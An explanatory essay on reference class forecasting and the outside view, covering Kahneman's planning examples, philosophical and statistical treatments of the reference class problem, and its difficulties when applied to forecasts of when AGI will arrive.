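# Choosing a reference class when forecasting AI progress, and when the outside view should end a debate

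## Outside views, inside views and reference classes

Taking an outside view means forecasting a case from what happened in similar past cases, setting aside the details of the case itself. The idea comes from the psychology of judgment, and planners of large projects later adopted it. Since the late 2000s, people have also used it to argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), especially about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasts of this kind differ by decades. AI resembles many past developments, and the forecast depends on which of them a person compares it with.

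The standard illustration of the inside and outside views is a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told many times. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one member of the team, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox was dean of education at the Hebrew University and an expert on curricula. He answered that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than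 seven years or taken more than ten. Asked how the present team compared with the others, Fox said it was below average, but not by much.

The team talked this over for a few minutes and carried on. Eight years later, after Kahneman had left the country, the team finished the book, but nobody ever used it.

Fox had made two forecasts of the same project within minutes of each other. The first, on his slip of paper, was about two years, like everyone else's. It was an inside view, a forecast that reasons about the details and causes of the case at hand, here the chapters already written and those still to write. Kahneman and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), trace such forecasts to a strong tendency to treat every problem as unique, which leads people to base their estimates on plans and scenarios. Fox's second forecast was an outside view. It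 relied on the statistics of cases that resembled the project in the relevant respects, without trying to foresee how the project itself would unfold. The reference class is that set of cases, here the teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch. The base rate is the share of the class that had a given outcome, which for giving up was 40 percent.

Ignoring a project's details can improve a forecast because planners who focus on them tend to underestimate the chance of delay. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gives the example of a building, which is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one by one dismisses them all. But a project exposed to twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5 percent chance, has about a 64 percent chance of running into at least one. The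 curriculum team ran into divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Nobody could have listed these in advance, but the other teams had presumably had similar problems, and their completion times already included the delay.

The story illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. Kahneman called the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke, and in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (Kahneman, 2007) he admitted he was unsure whether he remembered the event or only the story. Experiments in which people predict when they will finish a task provide better evidence. Kahneman also said the method requires a "properly chosen" reference class. This was easy for the curriculum, because other teams had done the same job, but he told the 2007 audience that determining the class generally involves many difficulties.

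### The three steps

Reference class forecasting turns the exchange with Fox into an explicit procedure. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new one.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
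3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Fox did a rough version of all three steps from memory. His reference class was curriculum teams, of which 40 percent had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He placed his own team a little below the middle.

For AI the trouble lies in the first step, and some arithmetic shows how much can hang on it. Kahneman and Tversky's version of the procedure has five steps, because it also lets in the expert's impression of the particular case, at a discount. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books in its class sell 4,000 on average. Shown two manuscripts, the editor can tell which will sell better 80 percent of the time. Twice that share minus one, or 0.6, is a crude measure of predictability, which runs from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight. The corrected forecast keeps only that fraction of the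 gap between the class average and the editor's hunch:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

Write *r* for predictability and the same rule becomes

forecast = (1 − *r*) × class average + *r* × impression of the case.

The choice of class therefore matters more when outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose we move the manuscript to a class whose books average 10,000 copies. With *r* at 0.6, the forecast rises from 8,800 to 11,200. With *r* at 0.1, it more than doubles, from 4,800 to 10,200. Nobody has a record of successful predictions about the arrival of AGI from which to estimate *r*, and a cautious forecaster would set it low. The forecast would then be close to the average of whichever class he or she picked.

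Kahneman and Tversky knew that an expert can usually think of several reference classes. In their example, a manuscript could be grouped with other books by its author, books on its topic or hardcover novels in general. The widest class gives the best statistics but mixes very different books. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky thought the topic might be the best choice here, but they offered no formula for the general case. In a 2003 article quoted in *The outside view*, an online chapter on forecasting from past cases, Lovallo and Kahneman wrote that choosing a class involves "both art and science". Their example is a manager who plans to make olefins, a group of basic petrochemicals, by a new process. The manager's instinct is to look at existing olefin plants, but other chemical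 plants that tried out a new process may be a better guide, since the newness of the process may affect the outcome more than the product does. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, a podcast for executives, Lovallo later recommended getting everyone to agree on the cases before anyone sees the answer, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The group could still agree on a poor class.

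Some forecasts may have no usable reference class. Kahneman and Tversky described many prediction problems as "essentially unique", such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. On such questions, they wrote, the expert has to rely on evidence about the particular case alone. The date of AGI looks very much like the date of a leukemia cure. They suggested that forecasting a different quantity could partly solve the problem. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, for example, but easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran their budgets. Lovallo is more confident, and says he has always been able to find a reference after abstracting a little. Flyvbjerg takes a middle position. He recommends the method for most projects, but concedes that the class is harder to choose for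 unfamiliar technologies and that an outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes. Lovallo is surely right that some class can always be found, but a very abstract class may not tell a forecaster much about the case.

### Other things that go by the name

In discussions of AI the phrase "outside view" covers a good deal more than this procedure. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, listed the things he had heard people call an outside view over two years of conversations. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class, and complained that the others borrowed its good name. Tom Davidson's forecast of transformative AI, which uses four reference classes, was his example of the real thing. The list also held these:

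- Trend extrapolation continues a measured series along a fitted curve. Someone might reason that AGI would bring enormous economic growth, and then date it by extending the curve of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The evidence is a single series, with no set of finished cases behind it.
- Deference means adopting the opinion of a large group, for example the typical answer in a survey of AI researchers. The forecaster consults people and leaves it to them to consult the past.
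- A prior is the probability a person starts from before looking at the evidence. People call the arrival of AGI unlikely "on the outside view" when they mean that it feels like a rare sort of event, and have counted nothing.
- Correction for bias can look like this: a forecaster notices that the people around him are there because they think AI is a big deal, suspects that they expect it too soon, and moves his own date back. Intuition decides how far. In the original method the class supplies the correction.
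- Distrust of strange claims is the thought that talk of AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction and is therefore probably wrong.
- Averaging combines several methods with weights that the forecaster picks by feel, as when someone finds a model of AI progress compelling but gives it only half the weight.

Kokotajlo added analogy after an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. An analogy argues from one or a few cases that loosely resemble the new one. Under Yudkowsky's proposed test, a forecaster is making an analogy, whatever he calls it, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. For example, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues from one field to another when he calls mathematics "a preview of what will happen to AI research".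 His supporting reasons, chiefly that both fields have many results that are easy to check, are an inside view. As another reader replied to Yudkowsky, the test marks a difference of degree. Even a person who predicts next year from the last ten years has to judge that next year will be like them, though that judgment is much safer than the one Patel needs.

With some effort, one can rewrite several of the other practices as reference class forecasts. Distrust of strange claims relies on the class of strange-sounding claims, most of which turn out false. Deference relies on the record of experts in the field. But rewriting a practice this way doesn't improve it until somebody counts the cases, and for strange claims about technology it is hard to see who would draw up the list or decide which claims are strange.

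Kokotajlo also listed things people call an inside view, and this list overlaps with his outside-view list. Trend extrapolation is on the inside-view list when it comes with an argument for why that trend is the right one. A model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra is on both lists. It estimates how much computation training a transformative AI would need, using biological quantities such as the computation done by a brain as a guide, and projects when someone could afford that much. The model looks like an inside view compared with extrapolating world output, because it involves reasoning about what drives AI progress, but it looks like an outside view compared with simply deferring to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

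Lovallo told McKinsey that he and Kahneman "really screwed up" when they chose the term "outside view", because people take it to mean the view of an outside party, while they meant statistical data. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Inside vs. outside view* lists further uses, including a contrast between looking at one's own situation in the first person and in the third.

### What is at stake for AI

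Well-informed people disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, how fast AI will improve, and whether the change will continue past economic and technological trends or break with them. In late November 2026 Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, put such questions to Kokotajlo and to Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence, roughly AI that outdoes the best human experts in every field, in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mainly about whether AI systems that do AI research will set off a loop of ever faster progress. Erdil thought this 10 to 20 percent likely over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects a sharp break, with automated research producing in one year as much progress as separates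 the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, from GPT-6.

An outside view on that last question requires something to compare AI with, and sensible comparisons can lead to opposite forecasts. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with the Internet, which is both an invention that changed how people live and produce and a recent advance in communications. Someone who focuses on the first description may group it with agriculture and expect a new era of much faster growth, while someone who focuses on the second may group it with television and expect a popular medium in an economy that grows about as it did before.

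## Why the same case belongs to many reference classes

Most things that people want to forecast fit several reference classes. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated this with a fifty-year-old Englishman who has consumption (tuberculosis). An insurer estimating how long he will live could use the death rate for all humans, for males, for Englishmen of fifty and over, or for consumptives. He belongs to all of these classes, but they have different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among them. This is called the reference class problem.

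Courts also have to choose among reference classes. In December 1991, officers at Kennedy Airport in New York caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and the sentencing guidelines called for an estimate of the total. The court first multiplied the known load by eight, which gave about 3.4 kilograms, but that judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence" (Buchholz 2023, *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*). The next estimate used 117 Nigerian smugglers whom officers had caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last known trips. All smugglers at the airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport, would also have been reasonable classes. Shonubi was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and an estimate based on toll collectors would presumably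 have been zero.

### Reichenbach's rule

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave reference classes their name, proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For Venn's patient, the insurer would use consumptive Englishmen aged fifty and over if the records held enough of them, and otherwise drop one property and try again. A narrower class leaves out fewer facts about the man, and Buchholz cites formal results that favor narrowness. But the class must be large enough to give reliable statistics, so the narrowing stops before the case itself is the only member. The first calculation in the Shonubi case had narrowed that far, because it relied on the only load anyone had weighed.

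Reichenbach's rule doesn't always pick out a class, because many classes overlap without either lying inside the other. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, repeats an old example about Jones, who is a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose that 99 percent of Texans are millionaires, that 1 percent of philosophers are, and that nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Neither group is narrower than the other, so we can't use the rule to infer whether Jones is rich. Reichenbach accepted that no inference follows in such a case, and held that the only remedy is to collect data on the overlap. Somebody could in principle survey Texan philosophers. But if we narrow the class enough to include everything that seems important about AGI, only AGI is left, and it hasn't happened yet.

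The word "reliable" is also a problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek called the notion vague and doubted that a large enough sample would capture it. Buchholz answers that, when the aim is prediction, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions. This definition is sensible, but a forecaster can apply it only after some outcomes are known.

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, added a requirement in the 1970s to keep classes from becoming needlessly narrow. Start with a broad class *A* and an outcome *B*. A further property *C* is statistically relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome within the class, that is, if

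P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*).

Under Salmon's rule, a forecaster divides the class by every relevant property and no others, to get the broadest homogeneous class. A forecaster estimating the survival of forty-year-olds would divide them by whether they smoke, but not by the color of their front doors. This avoids wasting data, as Reichenbach's rule might. But a class is homogeneous only if no possible way of dividing it further is relevant, and Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that nobody can verify this with a finite amount of data. The rule also doesn't help with Jones, because both of his properties are relevant and they shift the forecast in opposite directions.

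### Other accounts of probability

Reichenbach was a frequentist, meaning he took a probability to be the frequency of an outcome in a class. On that account, a single event has no probability until somebody names a class for it. Hájek argued in 2007 that the main alternatives to frequentism also have reference class problems, so switching to one of them would not avoid the difficulty.

On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally likely possibilities in which the event happens, so it depends on how one divides the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters. The chance that a cube has a side of 1 centimeter or less is one half if all lengths are equally likely, and one eighth if all volumes are. On the logical account, a probability is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence one includes. On the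 propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on which features one includes in the set-up. An insurer, for example, could ask about the tendency of a consumptive to die within the year, or about that of an Englishman.

Subjectivists, who take probabilities to be degrees of belief, can avoid choosing a reference class if they require only that beliefs be consistent with one another. But Hájek called such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anybody should let probability guide a decision. A subjectivist who adds that beliefs ought to match known frequencies has to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point against Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors read the probability for a single patient as a degree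 of belief. Devanesan replies that the hard part of such a judgment is deciding which objective considerations should count, and that Fuller's reading leaves this open. Likewise, someone who believes to degree 0.3 that AGI will arrive by 2040 still needs a reason for 0.3.

Hájek splits the problem into two questions. The first is metaphysical: what is the probability of an event, really? He thought this question disappears if every probability is the probability of one thing given another. The chance of survival given consumption and the chance of survival given that one is an Englishman of fifty are then different quantities, and they don't conflict, just as a man's height doesn't conflict with his weight. The second question is which of these probabilities a person should act on, as the insurer must when setting a single premium. Hájek conceded that this question remains.

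### The cost of a wide class and of a narrow one

Statistics does not settle which class is the right one, but it does show what each choice costs. Suppose a hospital wants to know the chance that a certain patient will be back within twelve weeks of going home. Imagine an endless supply of patients exactly like her, of whom a share *t* would return, and call *t* her true rate. The hospital chooses a class in which the long-run rate is *p*, looks up *n* past patients from that class, and uses the share of them who returned as its forecast. Then

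expected squared error = (*p* − *t*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The first term is the mismatch between the class and the patient, which more data on the class will not reduce. The second is sampling error. The share in a sample of *n* varies randomly around *p*, and varies more when *n* is small. Narrowing the class usually reduces the mismatch but increases the sampling error.

Suppose the true rate is 20 percent and the hospital can choose from three reference classes. The errors below are in percentage points, after taking square roots.

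| Class | Rate in class | Past cases | Mismatch | Scatter | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5% | 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.7 | 15.0 |
| Heart patients over seventy | 15% | 60 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Heart patients over seventy who live alone | 18% | 8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 13.7 |

The rate for the class of all patients can be estimated very precisely, but that class includes many patients unlike this one. The narrowest class resembles the patient most, but it has only eight cases, so its forecast is hardly better than the widest class's. There is about a one in five chance that none of the eight returned, in which case the hospital would forecast zero. The middle-sized class gives the best forecast here, although its rate is further from the truth than the narrow class's rate. If the narrow class had about 35 cases, it would forecast about as well as the middle-sized one.

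This calculation used the patient's true rate, and the hospital can't rank the classes without it. If the records stayed the same but the true rate were 10 percent, the typical errors would be 5.0 points for the wide class, 6.8 for the middle one and 15.8 for the narrow one, so the wide class would now be best. A forecaster can estimate the scatter from the sample size, but to calculate the mismatch he needs the true rate, which is what he is trying to find.

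A hospital can get around this because it sends thousands of people home every year. It can forecast for many of them by each method, wait twelve weeks and see which method did better. When comparable cases are few, this test isn't possible, and scatter also becomes a serious problem. A class of five cases with a rate of 20 percent has a typical error of 18 percentage points, even when it matches the new case perfectly.

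### Letting the data choose a class

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model, and that lawyers can borrow statisticians' tools. In Cheng's example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their ordinary risk is low. The other side points out that she smokes, or that she takes hormone supplements. Jurors' intuition would reject an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but neither lawyer will propose one, and intuition is of little use in choosing between two plausible classes.

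Cheng compares choosing a reference class to fitting a curve to data on students' study hours and grades. A class that is too wide is like a straight line, which may miss a real bend in the data. One that is too narrow is like a very flexible curve, which overfits by following chance patterns in one group of students and so predicts the next group badly.

Statisticians have several criteria for striking the balance. The one that Cheng's longer essay discusses is Akaike's information criterion,

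AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates and *L* is the probability it gives to the observed data when those quantities take their best-fitting values. A lower score is better, so each extra quantity has to earn its place. Take a hundred patients, of whom 15 returned. Twenty of them live alone, and 5 of those returned, or 25 percent. Of the other eighty, 10 returned, or 12.5 percent. Should the forecast for someone who lives alone be 15 percent or 25 percent? A model with a single rate for everybody scores 86.5, and one with two rates scores 86.8, so the criterion narrowly favors the undivided class even though the rate among those who live alone is twice as high. With a thousand patients in the same proportions, the scores are 847.4 and 831.8, and the hospital should divide the class.

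Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the single best model of a phenomenon, and so nobody can find the single best reference class. A court doesn't need it, because the jury only has to decide which of two proposed classes is better. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* warns that model selection criteria of this kind stop protecting against overfitting when people design a model after looking at the data, or when they let in a great many candidates without a positive reason for each. Someone who has already made up his mind about AGI and then looks for reference classes runs both risks.

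The criterion is also hard to apply to AI because it compares models of the same data. In the hospital example, both models had to account for the same hundred patients. The classes that people propose for AGI rarely divide up a single set of records, so it makes no sense to compare the score of a model of past inventions with that of a model of economic history.

Franklin, replying to Cheng, recommends a simpler method. The forecaster first finds which features of past cases are associated with the outcome, and discards any that are irrelevant or redundant. For house prices, this would probably mean keeping the number of bathrooms and dropping the street number. The right class then consists of the cases that share all the relevant features with the new one. If the class is large enough, standard statistics can be used to judge how reliable the resulting estimate is. In one of Franklin's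 examples, eighteen of twenty cars on a surveillance video ran a red light, so the estimated probability that the defendant's car did too is 90 percent. With only twenty cars, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent.

If the class has too few members, the forecaster must use wider classes that share only some of the features. These will often give conflicting estimates, as they do for Jones. Franklin calls the problem of combining them "unsolved", and says that the parties may end up arguing over whether being a Texan or being a philosopher is more relevant to wealth. He also allows people to use what they already know about relevance, provided that experts or opposing lawyers can question it. For example, a court can decide without data that collecting tolls is irrelevant to how much heroin a man carries. Few data exist for AGI, so nearly all judgments of relevance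 would be made this way, based on somebody's inside view of what drives AI progress.

### Testing classes on the past

When records are plentiful, a forecaster can test many ways of building a reference class and keep the one that would have worked. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, did this with 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019 to forecast sales growth over periods of up to ten years. For each firm, Theising found the firms in earlier records that most resembled it on chosen variables, required at least 20 of them, and used the whole spread of their later growth as the forecast.

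Each firm therefore got its own class. An older method, by Mauboussin and Callahan, sorted firms by size into fixed tenths, with an extra group for the top 1 percent, so the class for a firm near the edge of its tenth can leave out some of the firms closest to it in size. Theising also compared the new classes with ordinary industry groups and with the class of all recent firms.

Theising scored each class by checking where the firm's actual growth fell among the outcomes of the class members. If the forecasts are good, a tenth of the firms should land in the bottom tenth of their classes, another tenth in the next, and so on. Past sales growth and past profit margins were good variables for building classes. Adding balance-sheet and stock-market figures, and compressing all the variables into a few composite ones, improved the results by 38 to 71 percent, depending on the forecast horizon.

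This is as close as anyone has come to choosing a reference class by experiment, but the score doesn't measure how well a class distinguishes between firms. If growth rates stay stable, a class of all firms will also spread the outcomes evenly, even though it gives a slow-growing utility and a new software company the same forecast. Theising says that the aim was this even spread, known as calibration, and that making the forecasts as narrow as possible came second. Firms also drop out of the records, so only about 48 percent of the observations could be followed for ten years, compared with 97 percent for one year.

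The method also assumes that the relationship between a firm's past and its growth stays much the same from one period to the next. Forecasters can partly check that assumption against seventy years of accounts. To apply the method to AGI, they would need many similar developments, with measurements taken before each one and outcomes known afterward. They would also need to believe that the causes of technical progress had stayed the same, which people dispute.

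### Blending narrow and wide classes

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the eight heart patients who live alone and the larger group of heart patients. Statisticians often use partial pooling, which pulls the figure for a narrow class toward that of a wider one, and pulls harder when the narrow class has few members. A simple version is

pooled rate = (*n* × share in narrow class + *m* × rate in wide class) / (*n* + *m*).

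Here *n* is the number of cases in the narrow class, and *m* is the weight given to the wide class, measured in cases. With *m* at 20 and the wide rate at 15 percent, a hospital where none of the eight patients returned would forecast an 11 percent chance that the next one will, rather than zero. If four of the eight had returned, it would forecast 25 percent rather than 50. Kahneman and Tversky correct the editor's hunch in the same way, using the hunch in place of the narrow class.

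*m* is hard to choose. It should be large if narrow groups tend to resemble the wider class, and small if they differ a lot. A hospital with hundreds of such groups can measure how much their rates vary and set *m* accordingly. With only one narrow group, the forecaster has to guess *m*, and the guess greatly affects the forecast. If four of the eight patients returned, the forecast is 43 percent with an *m* of 2 and 16 percent with an *m* of 200. Pooling also requires that one class lie inside the other, or at least that both have the same kind of outcome.

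When the classes merely overlap, calculating the probability takes more information than people usually have. In the Jones example, suppose that being a Texan and being a philosopher are independent evidence about wealth, meaning that among millionaires, and also among everyone else, philosophers are as common in Texas as elsewhere. If 1 percent of the whole population are millionaires, being a philosopher doesn't change a person's chances of being rich, but being a Texan greatly raises them, and Jones is 99 percent likely to be rich. If half the population are millionaires, the two facts cancel and the probability is 50 percent. If 99 percent are millionaires, the probability is 1 percent. The figures for Texans and philosophers alone are compatible with all three answers, and without the assumption of independence, other answers are possible too.

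### Weighing several outside views

People who have several unrelated reference classes tend to average the forecasts from them. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, defended this approach for hard forecasts. He describes someone choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco. Online reviews provide one outside view, a friend's opinion another, and the visitor's general liking for Asian food a third. The visitor weights each by how well it tends to predict which meals he enjoys. He can then adjust the result with an inside view if he knows something unusual about that evening, such as having just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour.

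Muehlhauser recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind people that they have picked one of several. That seems right. It is harder to justify how much weight each class should get in an AGI forecast, because nobody has watched a series of AGIs arrive and noted which class predicted them best. The visitor, by contrast, has eaten in hundreds of restaurants and knows how often his friend has been wrong.

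Averaging also can't correct an error that all the classes share. The rates in the hospital example were 5, 15 and 18 percent. No weighted average of these can exceed 18, so none can reach the true rate of 20. Only an adjustment from outside the classes could bring the estimate up to 20, and that adjustment would be an inside view.

The standard Bayesian method of combining models gives each model a weight equal to the probability that it is the correct one. As a reader of Muehlhauser's post explained, Monteith and colleagues found in 2011 that this often predicts worse than cruder methods, because it assumes that exactly one of the models is true. They instead weighed different mixtures of models against one another, which in their tests predicted better than both the standard method and the cruder ones. This approach suits reference classes well, since hardly anyone believes that one class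 of past events is the true one for AGI and the rest are irrelevant. But it estimates its weights from data, just as the visitor does.

Manheim, a "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), is less hopeful about weights. *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) describes the difficulty of finding a base rate for real questions, such as how long Kim Jong Un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68, but his father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. A better class might be dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program and was later killed, but Kim is the only member of that last class. Tesla's share price is just as hard to forecast this way. It was $1,800 at the time but had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year, so its own recent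 history was a poor guide.

Manheim concludes that "models induce reference classes". A demographer and a political scientist will group Kim with different people because they have different ideas about what kills a dictator. One reader replied that the set of possible classes isn't well defined. A market of *N* stocks has 2 to the power *N* possible groups of stocks, even before anyone chooses a time period, so there is no natural list of classes to weight. Manheim agreed that weights are at best a partial answer and thought a better model would help more. For example, a forecaster who treats share prices as a random walk, in which each change is independent of the last, needs to know how much such prices usually move rather than which past prices resemble $1,800, so the exact choice of comparison stocks matters much less.

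This seems to be the best available advice, but it has a drawback. People turn to an outside view largely because they distrust their own understanding of a case. If they use that understanding to choose the reference class, any mistake in it will carry over into the base rate.

### Many forecasts and a single one

Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem gets easier when someone makes many forecasts together. They distinguish the problem for an individual from the problem "at scale", where a model assigns a probability to everyone in a population. At scale, two models could both fit a hospital's records and still disagree about thousands of people. Roth and Tolbert prove that, with enough data, the hospital can always find a good reason to follow one of them.

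Suppose two models have forecast each of 10,000 patients' chance of returning to the hospital. For 600 of them, model A's forecasts average 30 percent and model B's average 10 percent. These 600 patients are a reference class that nobody would have thought of beforehand. The group has only one actual return rate, so the models can't both be right, and the hospital can look up what happened. If 27 percent returned, model B's forecasts for this group were 17 points too low on average, and raising them by 17 points makes the model more accurate. If 20 percent returned, both models were off by 10 points and need correcting.

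The general proof repeats this step. Let *ε* be the largest disagreement the hospital will tolerate, and suppose that the models differ by more than *ε* on at least a share *ε* of the population. Model A gives the higher figure for some of these people, and model B does for the rest. At least one of these groups contains a share of *ε*/2 or more of the population. The models' average forecasts for that group differ by more than *ε*, so at least one model misses the group's actual rate by more than *ε*/2. Correcting that model's forecasts for the group lowers its average squared error by an amount on the order of *ε*³. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end, and when they do, the models differ by more than *ε* on less than a share *ε* of the population.

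This takes a moderate amount of data. For two fairly accurate models, Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases would bring the forecasts within 5 points of each other for 95 percent of people, with 95 percent confidence. The number of cases needed doesn't grow with the amount of information the hospital holds on each patient. Every correction improves accuracy, so supporters of either original model have reason to accept the result.

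The proof doesn't help a particular patient who wants to know her own chance. Buchholz had hoped for more from deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. For some problems with very large data sets, these networks can use a very large number of features of each case without overfitting, which Buchholz likens to drawing reliable statistics from an extremely narrow class. Roth and Tolbert reject this claim because networks that are equally accurate overall often give different forecasts for the same person. That seems a strong objection, since networks that had found the right class for each individual ought to agree about individuals.

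The arrival of AGI is like the case of the single patient. It will happen at most once, so two forecasters who disagree about it can't look up the outcome in 600 similar cases and correct whoever was further off. It also isn't clear that it has a true rate in the sense used above. We can imagine endless copies of a patient fairly easily, but it is hard to say what should vary and what should stay fixed across endless copies of the history of computing.

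A forecaster might try to bring AGI under the guarantee by treating it as one item in a large population, such as all the technologies that people have tried to predict. This is worth doing because a method that fails on other technologies deserves less trust on AGI. But choosing the population means choosing a reference class. The guarantee also covers only most of the population. With *ε* at 5 percent, two models could agree closely on 95 percent of all technologies and give completely different forecasts for the rest. AGI could easily be among the rest because it is unlike most other inventions.

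## Where forecasts from past cases beat detailed judgement

Researchers have tested the outside view mainly on work with a due date, such as essays, Christmas shopping and railways. There are many similar cases to compare, someone usually estimates the time or cost beforehand, and the actual figure is known within days or years. Most of this research concerns the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late.

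### Students and their deadlines

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reported five studies of students in Canada. One followed 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis. Their best estimates of the time remaining averaged 33.9 days, but the 33 who finished took 55.5 days on average. The other four had not finished two semesters later. Each student also predicted when they would finish if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by that date.

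The students' forecasts were still quite informative. Those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Although most students finished later than their best estimates, moving the dates back did not make them more accurate overall. The worst-case dates, which were about two weeks later, missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates. Many of the best estimates were within ten days of the actual date, while some theses were extremely late, so later dates improved some forecasts and worsened others.

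Students were also too optimistic about smaller tasks. About a hundred of them named some schoolwork and another job, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. The schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the other jobs took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. On average, the students had been 74 percent sure they would finish their schoolwork by the time they predicted, but only 37 percent did. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest, so the students probably believed their predictions.

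Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while making such forecasts. About 74 percent of their thoughts were about the future, nearly all of them plans, while only 3 percent were about possible obstacles and 7 percent were about past experiences. When students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that project, more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness. Someone who blames a delay on visiting relatives, for example, will expect to get everything done once the relatives leave.

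The researchers then tested whether remembering the past improves a forecast. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, due in either one week or two, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this, worked out when they would finish the new exercise if they followed the same pattern, and described a plausible way they might finish then.

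| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to the exercise | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling the past made little difference to the students' forecasts unless they also applied it to the exercise. When they did, they were no longer too optimistic overall, but the forecasts missed by about as much as before because they were now as likely to be too late as too early.

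A pure outside view would have been less accurate on average than no recall at all. The students remembered typically finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished this exercise almost four days early. Forecasts copied from their past would have been about two and a half days too late on average, whereas the students who recalled nothing were 1.3 days too optimistic. Past habits were also a poor guide to who would finish sooner. They correlated only 0.19 with actual finishing times, compared with 0.66 for the students' own predictions. Buehler and colleagues didn't know why the students finished this exercise earlier than past work. Perhaps people finish an hour-long exercise sooner than ordinary coursework, in which case short assignments with deadlines were a poor reference class, even though they seemed a natural one.

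People are less optimistic about when others will finish a task than about when they will finish their own. In the last study, 123 new students predicted when students in the no-recall group would finish. They guessed 8.5 days on average, 1.7 days too long. Those who saw the other student's past finishing times predicted a slightly later finish than those who saw only that student's thoughts and plans.

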